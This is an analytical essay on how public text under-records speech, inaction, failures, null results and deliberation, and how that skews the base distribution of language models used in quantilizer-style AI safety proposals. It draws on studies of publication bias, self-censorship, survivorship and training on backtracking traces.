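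The web took decades to accumulate, so it is fairer to compare one year of speech with one year of uploads. On these figures, people speak roughly 100 to 270 times as much as they upload. Private messages and email together come to almost 900 trillion tokens a year, which is more than people upload but only about 2% of what they say.

The figures for private text are the weakest in the table. The email estimate assumes that one email in ten is unique and that these average 50 words. The message estimate starts from 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. Villalobos and colleagues convert 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year. At their own rate of 0.8 words per token, however, each message is about 7 tokens, which gives the 258 trillion above.

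Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the estimate for speech. With 2,197 participants and a standard deviation of 9,154 words, the standard error of the average would be about 200 words if the participants were a random sample of humanity. They weren't a random sample, since they came from four countries and none was younger than ten, and the recorders missed much of their talk at work. The average also assumes 17 waking hours. Tidwell and colleagues found that the average fell by about 338 words for each later year of data collection between 2005 and 2018, with a credible interval from 25 to 652. If that decline had continued, the average in 2026 would be about 9,500. Even if the true world average is half the measured one, people speak about 50 times as much as they upload by the low estimate, and with the 2007 average the ratio could be as high as 330.

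A loss this large could cause great distortion if it falls unevenly on different kinds of talk. If every uploaded word recorded a different spoken one, at most about 1% of speech would reach the web, and a particular kind of talk could be 100 times as common there as in life. The true limit is higher because most web text doesn't record conversation.

Conversations can stay private even after someone has written them down. In one study, 2,197 participants produced 631,030 recordings, which research assistants spent tens of thousands of hours transcribing. The researchers published the word counts but withheld the audio and transcripts to protect the participants' privacy.

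### Behavior that gives nobody a reason to write

Reporting bias affects talk as well as text, so speech is also a selective account of what people do. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers leave out the obvious. The paper found that writers in large text collections mentioned color less often for objects with one typical color than for objects that come in several. People probably describe conduct the same way, so a shopkeeper recounting her day mentions the supplier who never came but not the forty customers who paid and left.

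Someone who heard every conversation in the world would still have gaps in their knowledge. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the typical colors of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

There are additional reasons why skilled manual work leaves little text. A carpenter planing a door feels where it sticks and takes off a little more. Her hands are busy, she may have no words for what she feels, and nobody else needs to know. Manuals for this kind of work describe how the procedure should go, in a dozen steps, and leave out most of the small corrections.

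Inaction produces nothing and often has no date, and people rarely notice that they have chosen it. Similarly, people who give up on a language course or a business idea often never decide to stop. They just don't go back, and they have no result to announce. Researchers' unpublished studies are the best-known case.

Quiet refusal goes unrecorded because the person wants it to. An employee who dislikes an instruction may put it off until the manager forgets about it, and writing about this would defeat the purpose. Questions to colleagues also go unrecorded, though not because anyone is hiding them. A two-minute question across a desk can reverse a decision, but the email that follows contains only the decision, so the person seems to have made it alone.

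Such omissions can make harmful acts look more common even if nobody writes more about harm. In the earlier example of the hundred shopkeepers, half change nothing, rearrange the window or telephone regular customers. Suppose none of this reaches the corpus and the other seven actions are all equally likely to reach it. The share of each then doubles. Double charging rises from 1% to 2%, the average hidden cost from 10 to 20, and a 0.1-quantilizer's rate of fraud from 10% to 20%.

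Real fraudsters keep quiet about their fraud, which tends to make people look safer in the corpus than they are. Inaction can also do harm, as when a landlord ignores a broken smoke alarm, and if such neglect goes unrecorded, it has the same effect.

Refusing, asking and giving up also matter because they are ways people stop a plan from going too far. Someone who mentions a task to a friend and then drops it never writes the kind of plan Jermyn's prompt calls for. A quantilizer that samples continuations of the prompt therefore draws on plans written by people who went ahead.

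### What makes people write, and what they hold back

People mostly write when talking isn't enough. The reader may be far away, or may need the information next year. An employer or a law may require a record, or the writer may expect a dispute and want proof. Some people write for money, attention or help, and some because something strange happened to them. Each of these reasons leads people to record particular kinds of behavior, and on many days a person has none of these reasons to write.

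Even on Facebook, ordinary users write little. Villalobos and colleagues report that the average user makes one post and five comments a month. At the estimated lengths of posts and comments, that is about 150 words a month, which Tidwell's average participant would speak in an average 12 minutes awake.

People do not publish everything they start to write. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, measured this from inside the company. They followed a random sample of about five million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain for 17 days in July 2012. They counted a new post or comment as self-censored if the user typed at least five characters but did not share the text within ten minutes. Facebook's servers received a record that someone had entered text, but not the text itself.

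Of the 3.9 million of these users with usable data, 71% held something back at least once. They withheld 33% of posts and 13% of comments. The rate was 38% for posts to groups and 34% for users' own status updates, but 25% for posts on a friend's page or an event page. The 51% of users who withheld any posts withheld an average of 4.5 each.

Das and Kramer attribute the pattern to the audience users imagine. A status update goes to a vague mixture of friends, relatives and colleagues, while a post on a friend's page has an obvious reader. This explanation fits most of the figures but not the high rate for groups. Two of their predictions about audiences also failed. Users who made more use of tools for choosing an audience held back more, and users whose friends were more varied in age and politics generally held back less.

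Because the researchers never saw the text, they could not tell why anyone stopped. The data do not distinguish a user who feared an argument from one whose phone rang, one who decided to send a private message instead, or one who thought for eleven minutes and then posted. The study also missed everyone who thought of something to say but never typed it. And it cannot show which kinds of behavior the lost posts described, which we would need to know to say how T changed.

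The paper summarizes a diary study by Sleeper and colleagues that did ask about reasons. Eighteen Facebook users reported things they had thought of posting but hadn't. They wanted to avoid arguments, offending or boring people, and posting things that didn't fit the image they presented. Sometimes the technology was just inconvenient. Not wanting to offend would remove candor from the record, while not wanting to bore would remove routine. Eighteen people are too few to compare the size of the two effects.

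The Facebook figures limit how much this step can exaggerate any type of post or comment. If users publish 67% of the posts they begin, no type of post can be more than 1.5 times as common among published posts as among all those begun. For comments, the limit is 1.15 times. A type of post can still disappear completely, but most behavior that never becomes public text is lost before anyone starts typing.

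### Novels, diaries, forums and court records

Plenty of writing describes ordinary, private or failed behavior. Novelists write about people who hesitate, obey, back out and make tea, and they include thoughts that no bystander could observe. This gives a corpus many examples of the kinds of behavior that real people would never report about themselves. But novelists usually include a cup of tea because something important to the story happens over it, and they also decide how often characters cheat or quit to suit the story, so the frequencies in fiction need not match those in real life.

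Diarists record dull days and abandoned plans, often with no reader in mind. Some keep writing out of habit, but others start because of a journey, an illness or a war and stop when life returns to normal. Most diaries are never published. Publishers tend to choose those of famous people or of people who lived through terrible events.

Forums are the nearest public equivalent of asking a colleague. People post when they are stuck, so forums contain the failed repairs and basic questions that manuals omit. Someone whose repair worked the first time has nothing to ask. Many threads end without showing whether the person who asked fixed the machine or gave up. Forums are also small compared with the talk they stand in for. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the posts and comments on Reddit total about 0.6 trillion tokens, an amount that people worldwide speak in under seven minutes.

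Court records include behavior that nobody chose to report. A witness may have to say what time he locked the shop, and negligence cases are often about things people failed to do. Courts record these details because someone made an accusation or the parties could not settle a dispute. Most of the unlocked shop doors in court records therefore belong to shops that someone robbed. A reader who knew about unlocked doors only from trials would think them far more dangerous than they are.

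In each of these sources, an act got into writing partly because of what it was or what it led to. The voice recorders in the speech studies instead recorded at times set by a timer, so while people wore them, a boring minute was as likely to be recorded as an argument.

### An act that is missing and an act that is rarely described

Novels and court records mean that few broad kinds of behavior are entirely missing from the corpus. An act that writers rarely describe is a smaller problem than a missing one, because a researcher who knows its recording probability can estimate how often it happened. If ten records exist and one act in 100,000 leaves a record, people performed the act about a million times. This estimate is rough, because chance alone would typically move it by about a third, and if the recording probability is actually one in 200,000, the estimate should be two million. For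 an act with no records, the same calculation gives zero whatever the true number is.

An act can also be missing from a corpus by chance. Suppose a million people do something and each has one chance in ten million of leaving a record. The expected number of records is 0.1, and the probability that there are none is about 90%. If there are none, the corpus looks the same as it would if the act could never be recorded. A corpus that covered a hundred times as many people would contain about ten records, so more data helps here, though it wouldn't if the recording probability were zero.

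Whether an act is missing from public text depends on how specifically one describes it. Many texts describe giving up, but there may be none about giving up on a new supplier because a colleague looked doubtful. A language model can probably still write that scene, since its corpus mentions suppliers, colleagues and doubtful looks. How often the scene happens is harder to recover, since the encouraging result of Liu and colleagues covers only biases in word co-occurrence.

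A quantilizer can still choose a rarely described act, but will choose it too seldom if the model gives that act too little probability. It cannot choose an act the model never produces, however well that act would score. This is also true at q = 1, where the quantilizer imitates the model.

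## Success and persuasion in what gets published

For most human activities, nobody knows how many attempts people made for each one that reached print. Science is a partial exception because funders approve many studies before anyone knows the results, so researchers can later trace what became of each study on a funder's list. Scientists call the finished but unpublished studies the file drawer. Studies with null results, where statistical tests found no clear effect, are especially likely to end up there.

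### What happened to 221 experiments

A program called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) runs experiments inside surveys of representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals for peer review, and TESS accepted about 23% of them between 2010 and 2014. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

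| Result | Experiments | Written up | Published | Published, as a share of those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 87 (96%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 72 (88%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 17 (35%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |
| All | 221 | 176 (80%) | 106 (48%) | 60% |

Here we can count both what happened and what was published. If we apply the formula for T to kinds of result instead of behaviors, null results fall from 22% of H to 9% of T, while strong results rise from 41% to 53%. The shift is 0.09 bits, far less than the 0.79 bits in the invented example with the gamblers.

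Strong results were three times as likely as null results to be published. Nearly all of that difference arose before any editor saw a paper, because researchers were 2.7 times as likely to write up a strong result. Among results that were written up, strong ones were only slightly more likely to be published, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Editors still bear some responsibility when researchers don't write up null results, because authors try to guess what editors want. Franco and colleagues had detailed emails from 26 researchers who never wrote up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even if they found their own interesting. Nine had given the study a lower priority and worked on other projects. Two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of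 people who were easy to recruit. Their successful tests entered the literature, but the earlier failed ones did not.

The 17 null results that authors wrote up probably had the best prospects of publication, so their success with journals is weak evidence of how editors would have treated the other 31.

In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) repeated the exercise with later TESS projects, from a period when many scientists were campaigning for more open research. Researchers still tended not to write up null results, but this tendency was substantially weaker than in the previous decade. How likely a null result is to be written up therefore depends on when it was obtained, and a corpus that spans decades mixes different rates of reporting.

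### From a factor of 3 to a factor of 100

TESS experiments are unusual because they are expensive and have already passed a review. Franco and colleagues argue that the researchers who run them should therefore be more eager than most to publish a null result, so selection is probably at least as strong among other experiments.

A much larger study suggests that the bias toward publishing significant results is far stronger. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010, and checked the classifications against those of experts. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null results, while over 90% claimed at least one significant result. The researchers estimated that significant results were 10 to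 100 times as likely as null ones to be published.

Numbers of that size follow from a simple calculation. Published abstracts with a significant result outnumber purely null ones by roughly 90 to 2, or 45 to 1. If half of all studies find nothing, selection must favor significant studies by a factor of 45. If a fifth find nothing, the factor is about 11, and if 70% find nothing, it is 105.

The answer also depends on how many results an abstract contains. Suppose that, without selection, each abstract would report three independent results, each with an even chance of being null. Then only one abstract in eight would contain only null results, and the factor would fall to about 6.

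Some of the difference from the TESS figures comes from what each team counted. Franco and colleagues followed whole studies, while Briggs and colleagues looked at what authors put in their abstracts. The Briggs estimate therefore also reflects misleading reporting in published studies, where authors moved null results to an appendix or made them significant by trying several analyses (p-hacking).

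### Registered Reports as a near control

The best way to measure selection would be to compare the ordinary literature with one in which results had no effect on publication. Registered Reports come close to providing such a literature. A journal that offers them reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone has the results, so editors cannot favor positive findings and authors have much less to gain from hiding null ones.

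*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. If 44% is how often psychologists' hypotheses really succeed, a positive result is about 30 times as likely as a negative one to end up in a standard paper, since (96/4)/(44/56) is 30.5. Selective publication and p-hacking both contribute to that factor.

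Researchers chose their format instead of being randomly assigned one, so the comparison is not an experiment. Someone who suspects that a hypothesis is false has good reason to choose Registered Reports, where a negative result doesn't prevent publication. The format has also attracted people who want to check earlier findings. *Registered Reports*, an editorial on the format, presents it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for repeating studies and reporting negative results. Researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it, so these hypotheses may fail more often than new ones. But if reviewers of the plans insist on larger samples, studies in this format will detect more of the effects that exist, which would make the gap smaller than it would be with equal samples. Scheel and colleagues call reduced publication bias or fewer false positives a plausible factor in the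 difference.

O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, used a closer control, matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two similar standard papers. The Registered Reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. Matching papers by their visible features does not control for what the authors privately expected. In a much smaller comparison of 12 papers of each kind, O'Mahony found some signs in the standard papers, but none in the Registered Reports, that authors had presented a hypothesis formed after the results as if they had held it all along.

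Even without a control group, psychology's published results suggest selection or flexible analysis. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field has combined very high rates of positive results with low statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect). If studies have 50% power, only half will find an effect even when every hypothesis is true. Without selection or flexible analysis, 96% positive results would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have very high power.

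### Wins against weak opponents

A published success can also be a poor guide when the test was easy. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe things like the flow of air over a wing, and computers can take a long time to solve them. Many researchers have tried to speed this up with machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that tried this for fluids and included a speed comparison with a standard method. They found 82 articles, whose authors claimed to beat the standard method in 76, reported doing worse in four, and had similar or varied results in two.

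McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 claimed wins relied on an unfair comparison. Some authors timed their method against a standard program set to a much higher accuracy, even though that program would run faster at a lower accuracy. Others compared their method with a slow standard method when a much faster one existed.

The two researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger standard methods, and the standard method did better in seven. The most cited article on the list had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times in the repeat. Another of the ten methods had seemed 24 times faster than the standard method but turned out to be 10 times slower. If seven tenths of all 60 unfair comparisons were reversed in the same way, 42 of the 76 reported wins would be losses. That is a rough guess, since the ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles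 on fairly simple problems.

McGreivy and Hakim also checked whether negative results go unreported. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative ones. For a more direct test, they took 60 articles on a different technique that is known to be slower than standard methods. Only five gave the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods.

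This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an article had to compare speeds to be included in the group of 76 but not in the group of 60. Only seven of those 60 compared speeds anywhere in the text, and about 70% of those seven put the comparison in the abstract, not far below the winners' 80%. Researchers with slow methods do seem to avoid the subject, but nobody counted how many researchers with fast ones avoided it too.

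### What a model cannot learn from successes

A model trained only on successful attempts has trouble distinguishing a reliable method from a popular one. Suppose chemists try a reaction 100 times in each of two solvents, and it succeeds 90 times in solvent A and 10 times in solvent B. If they publish only successes, the literature contains 90 reactions in A and 10 in B. Now suppose instead that chemists use A out of habit. They try it 900 times and succeed 90 times, but try B only 10 times and succeed every time. The literature is the same, although B is now the better solvent.

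A model trained on these papers would use solvent A in nine tenths of the procedures it wrote, whichever explanation was true. That share would not match how often chemists chose A, which was half the time under the first explanation and 99% of the time under the second. Data on failed reactions would show how often chemists chose A and which solvent worked better, provided that chemists recorded failures as faithfully as successes.

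There is some evidence that training on failures helps real models. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, reports that a language model became better at predicting chemical reactions after Toniato and colleagues added failed reactions to its training in 2025. Lee argues that these failures are informative because chemists seldom try things at random, so a failed attempt shows that something a trained person considered reasonable did not work. Lee also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers improved a generative model using only failed attempts, on tasks where success was very rare.

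Lee suggests separating failed experiments that were flawed from sound ones that found nothing, with a third group for cases where nobody can tell. If a reaction failed because the solvent was contaminated, a model that learned to avoid the reaction would have learned the wrong lesson. The categories are preliminary and untested.

Lee claims more broadly that language models absorb the optimism of the literature and overestimate how often experiments succeed. To test this, Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, giving models only what was known when each trial began, and asking for the probability of success. A second experiment would also give the models records of related trials that succeeded, failed or both. Lee has run neither experiment. In the first, a model's training data may already include the results of a completed trial, so it would be safer to use trials that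 reported their results after that data ended.

### The null result gap

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) is about AI systems that search the scientific literature, propose hypotheses, test them and write up the results. To measure the distortion in that literature, Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. A finding replicates if a repeat of the study finds the same effect. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from a claimed success rate of 92%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35, and Chauhan describes all three as rough.

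Both shares in this gap concern published hypotheses, so despite its name, the gap does not count missing null results. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them are true, and researchers detect and publish exactly those 100. The file drawer then contains 900 studies, but the gap is zero.

A replication rate is also a poor estimate of the share of findings that are true, because a repeat study can miss a real effect, especially a small one. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* describes a model in which 91% of significant findings are true, and a minor variant of it gives an expected replication rate of 45%. With Chauhan's 92%, the gap in such a field would be 0.47 using the replication rate and about 0.01 using the share of true findings.

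The psychology estimate also subtracts a figure for one group from a figure for another. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* explains that the 36% refers to 97 studies that had all originally reported significant results. The rate of claimed success in that group was therefore 100%, and the gap was 0.64.

Newer data lead to a different result again. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers in 54 journals and found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. For a subsample of 200 papers, they also collected every claim, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were significant. The gap between the two rates is about 40 percentage points. But they tried 13 ways of judging whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rates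 ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the gap could be anywhere from 15 to 61 points.

The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, because chance inflated some of the original effects. A reader of the published papers would still expect effects about two and a half times as large as those found in the replications.

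Chauhan also argues that AI systems would enlarge the gap by retrieving mostly positive papers, summarizing them too favorably, and then approving of the resulting confident text. Chauhan assigns these three steps factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18, but acknowledges that all three are assumptions loosely based on research about related problems. The definition also requires each factor to be at least 1, so the index cannot show when a system corrects the bias.

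The index also counts publication bias twice. Chauhan bases the retrieval factor partly on the finding by Franco and colleagues that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published. That selection happens before any system retrieves anything, and it has already shaped the literature the gap describes.

Without the index, Chauhan still has a good argument. Psychologists once published many studies of "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, before a large study across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistent evidence and could propose new treatments based on it without inventing any facts. Experiments on real systems would have to measure how often this happens.

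The file drawer also matters for a quantilizer because it hides typical human behavior. In the TESS data, the most common response to a null result was to drop it, as 31 of 48 research teams did. Scientific papers hardly ever describe this, so a model that had learned about research from journals would rarely produce that behavior.

### Survivors' accounts of companies and careers

Outside science, there is seldom a list of attempts to check published accounts against. Selection can also happen without an editor or a decision to hide anything. When a company closes, it stops issuing reports and its managers stop giving interviews about its strategy. This is survivorship selection, in which the record depends on who lasts long enough to add to it.

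Survival affects how much people write as well as whether they write at all. If 200 companies each publish one report a year, and half close after two years while the other half last for twenty, the short-lived half writes only 200 of the 2,200 reports, or 9%. The short-lived companies also wrote most of their reports before they knew they would fail.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how survivorship bias affects language models that give financial advice. Companies that fail or quietly leave the market get less news coverage than active ones, so people who write test questions from the news ask little about bankruptcies. A model can then do well on the test without being able to recognize a company in trouble. Of 164 research papers on language models in finance, only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

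Ignoring failures can greatly change an average. If nine companies in ten survive and gain 10% while the tenth fails and loses 60%, the average return is 3%, but the average among survivors is 10%.

Kong and colleagues also cite findings that language models tend to favor the stocks of large companies when the evidence conflicts, and that the models' confidence increases with company size. One would expect this from a corpus full of large companies that survived. But people also write more each year about large companies, and some large companies are safer investments, so these findings do not show how much of the preference comes from failed companies being missing from the corpus.

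Advice about careers has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 people run struggling businesses. Of these, 400 give up and 600 persist, and 30 of those who persist become rich and write books about it. All 30 books recommend persistence, and every author can truthfully say that they persisted before they succeeded. Yet only 5% of the people who persisted became rich. The books also contain no record of how the people who gave up fared, and many of them may have found better jobs. Persisting makes up 60% of H and 100% of this small T. A quantilizer that sampled from the books would never close a failing business, even with q = 1.

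When publishers accept only books by very wealthy people, many of those authors will have taken large risks, for the same reason that risky acts dominated the records above a high threshold.

The failures people write about are mostly of certain kinds. A company that collapses after a fraud may be in the newspapers for months. A founder who lost everything and recovered has a good story, but publishers usually want it because of the recovery. Someone who ran a shop for six years at a small loss and then took a job at the post office has failed in a much more common way, but is unlikely to write about it.

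Careers can also shape what scientists report. McGreivy and Hakim argue that jobs and promotions in their field depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful, which discourages researchers from publishing negative results. If the researchers with the most negative results leave, later papers will come from those who got better results or reported them more favorably. This survivorship selection would add to the bias from unpublished negative results, but the study did not follow any careers.

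### What audiences repeat

After publication, readers decide which texts to mention, quote and pass on, and every repetition counts in T. In science, citation counts measure part of this, since an article that cites a finding usually restates it.

O'Mahony found that papers with more positive results and fewer negative ones received more citations, both within the Registered Reports and within the standard papers. Editors had accepted the Registered Reports before seeing any results, so the preference there came from readers. This is a correlation, though, and positive papers may differ from negative ones in other ways that attract readers. The thesis found no significant relationship between a journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite it) and whether its papers supported their hypotheses.

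McGreivy and Hakim's citation counts for the 76 articles on fluids that claimed to win help show whether readers also prefer overstated results. The 60 articles with weak comparisons made up 79% of the total and received 85% of the citations (about 5,230 of 6,157). They also included nine of the ten most cited articles. But the median article with a strong comparison had slightly more citations, 25.5 against 18.5. A few famous articles account for most of the difference in the totals, and older articles have had longer to collect citations.

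These figures show that readers failed to filter out unfair comparisons, but not that readers were drawn to them. McGreivy and Hakim noticed that fair comparisons tended to show smaller improvements, so a reader looking for impressive speedups would have found more unfair ones without wanting them.

Readers may not filter out discredited work either. Chauhan cites research showing that scientists often keep citing retracted papers favorably. In another study Chauhan cites, a version of ChatGPT produced 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers without mentioning those problems in any report.

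A persuasive text may be false or may describe something very unusual. The claim of a 1,000-fold speedup persuaded many readers but did not hold up in a fair comparison. A founder's account of how she mortgaged her house and became rich may be accurate in every detail and still describe something that happens to one person in a thousand. A quantilizer's base distribution needs the right frequencies, which checking every statement in a corpus would not provide. For example, removing the false papers from the ego depletion literature would not add the experiments that researchers abandoned.

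Published text distorts how often different kinds of conduct occur when audiences reward some kinds more than others. Developers may add to this distortion when they use signs of popularity, such as upvotes, to choose training text. A false text does not necessarily distort these frequencies. For example, a shopkeeper who invents a dull day for her diary may describe ordinary shopkeeping very well.

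Persuasion matters especially for Jermyn's proposal, in which the model continues a description of how someone intends to carry out a task. Many real descriptions of this kind are written to persuade a funder, an investor or an employer. Those that succeed are more likely to become public, often after the author has rewritten them knowing how the work turned out. TESS rejected more than three quarters of the proposals it received. Even the accepted proposals, which researchers wrote before they had any results, were not public.

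## The deliberation missing from finished text

Even a frank account of an ordinary failure leaves out most of the thinking behind it. People make notes, start sentences, notice mistakes and change their minds, then publish a version that shows none of this. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) remark in a footnote to *Physics of Language Models* that someone who notices an error while writing an article will delete it. A text that keeps the errors, doubts and reversals is a deliberation trace, and training data made up of finished text contains few of these.

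### What drafting removes

Suppose a shopkeeper spends an evening writing a one-page plan for a second stall. She proposes a site by the station, works out that the rent would exceed the takings, and deletes the paragraph. She then considers the market square, doubts that she can staff it all week, calls her sister, and settles on Saturdays only. In the finished page, she proposes a Saturday stall in the square and gives two reasons. If she typed 2,000 words and kept 400, she removed 80% of the words but nearly all of the errors and doubts.

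Editing is another kind of selection. If each step in a writer's thinking counts as a behavior, then once her page is public, her conclusion has a recording probability close to 1 and each false start has one close to 0. Editing also hides the order of her thoughts, so a reason she thought of after deciding looks the same on the page as the one that made her decide.

Text that leaves out deliberation can still accurately show how often people do things, because people also act after they have thought. The omission causes trouble when a model has to decide without deliberating. Suppose 100 shopkeepers consider a large order of stock. Each works through the accounts, and only the 50 who can afford the order place it. All 100 publish stories that give the accounts and the decision but leave out the sums. A model that can't do the sums without writing them out may learn only that half of shopkeepers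 order. It will then order half the time, whatever the accounts show.

The frequency of ordering is exactly right, but half of the orders now come from shops that can't pay. If an unaffordable order has a hidden cost of 40, the average hidden cost rises from 0 to 10. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit on expected hidden cost rises from 0 to 100.

A perfect predictor of the corpus would not make this mistake, because the accounts determine the decision. So the missing sums matter only because they make the decision harder to predict.

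### Yudkowsky's argument about prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can be much harder than writing it. People may spend hours or days on a piece of text, but GPT-4 has to predict it in about 200 serial steps, depending on how many layers it has.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A person writing the list can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find its factors. The results section of a scientific paper is also harder to predict than to write, because the researchers only had to report what happened. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make can likewise take a great deal of skill, though making the mistake takes none. Yudkowsky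 concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

The limit of 200 steps applies to each token, so a model makes 1,000 passes to predict a 1,000-token essay, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training adjusts the earlier calculations to be useful for later tokens, so calculations made while predicting the introduction can help predict the conclusion. But in finished text, each pass has to predict a piece of the final version, so the model has no chance to write down a wrong sum and then correct it.

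Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion. One reviewer accepted that the training task is prediction, but complained that the post hardly argues for the claim in its title and last line about what the models are. In a long comment on the Alignment Forum copy, a reader agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human-level intelligence, but called some of the reasoning behind the final claims confused or wrong. Part of the dispute is over what makes one task harder than another. Predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person is easier than predicting it almost perfectly, so the comparison depends on the standard of performance. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

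A prediction task also doesn't determine how a system performs it. A comment on the LessWrong copy notes that a predictive model of physics can be used to run simulations, so a text predictor might work by simulating writers. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with the brain, which, according to one theory in neuroscience, learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and builds a model of the world in the process.

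The objection seems right. We can't infer from a task's difficulty that a model has solved it by inhuman means, or solved it at all. Yudkowsky says that GPT will not manage the list of products when the primes are large. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on what the model produces and how often, not on the process behind it. The guarantee is at risk when a person's thinking determined which of two actions they took and the model cannot reproduce the result of that thinking, as with the stock orders.

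### Training on errors and dead ends

If missing deliberation makes prediction harder, adding some to the training text should help. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded 500,000 searches, including the dead ends. About 57% of the searches reached a solution. They trained one small model on these records and another on the shortest correct solutions to the same puzzles.

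The model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the model trained on correct solutions. The search data contained about 285,000 correct solutions, while the other model's data contained all 500,000. Part of the advantage came from having more attempts, since a puzzle counted as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the output, and only the model trained on searches had learned to try several paths, as people do when they deliberate.

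Ye and colleagues trained models on computer-generated, school-level word problems. Before some steps of the solutions, they inserted a wrong step followed by a marker meaning "go back". The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the test problems needed up to 23. On the hardest test problems, a model trained on error-free solutions scored 78%. Models trained on solutions with a one-half chance of an inserted error before each step scored 94% or 95%, depending on the version of the task. Both kinds of model trained on the same number of tokens, so the training data with errors contained fewer problems.

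Noticing errors was easier than correcting them. With a small adjustment, a model trained only on correct solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a step was wrong. But making it discard the steps it judged wrong and try again raised its score on the hardest problems only from 78% to about 80%. Further training that changed few of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, didn't teach it to correct errors either. Retraining all the parameters did, but in this artificial setting at least, making up for what the first training text had lacked took about as much data as the original training.

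The models also made far fewer errors than their training text contained. If there is a 20% chance of a wrong step before each correct one, and the same chance of another after each wrong step, a twelve-step solution contains three errors on average. Models trained on such text went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. Ye and colleagues explain that the correct step was still the most likely one at every point, so a model set to favor likely continuations will usually produce it.

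That setting helps with solving problems, but it would be a mistake in a quantilizer, which has to sample from the base distribution as it is. If it doesn't, the rarer steps could be missing from the output even if someone had put them back into the corpus.

### Backtracking in 200,000 mathematical documents

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for deliberation in real web text after noticing that two models of about the same size learned very differently. They had trained both on Countdown by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%.

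The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking when an approach fails, dividing a problem into parts, and reasoning backward from the goal. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before the training began. When the researchers first trained Llama on 1,000 solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits, Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the same habits. Solutions filled with placeholder text did not help, so the improvement didn't come from length alone.

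They then had a larger Qwen model count the four habits in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages for training models in mathematics. Backtracking and checking were infrequent even there, though mathematics pages should be among the better places to find them because proofs and worked solutions show at least some steps. The sample doesn't cover pages on other subjects, where writers have less reason to show their steps.

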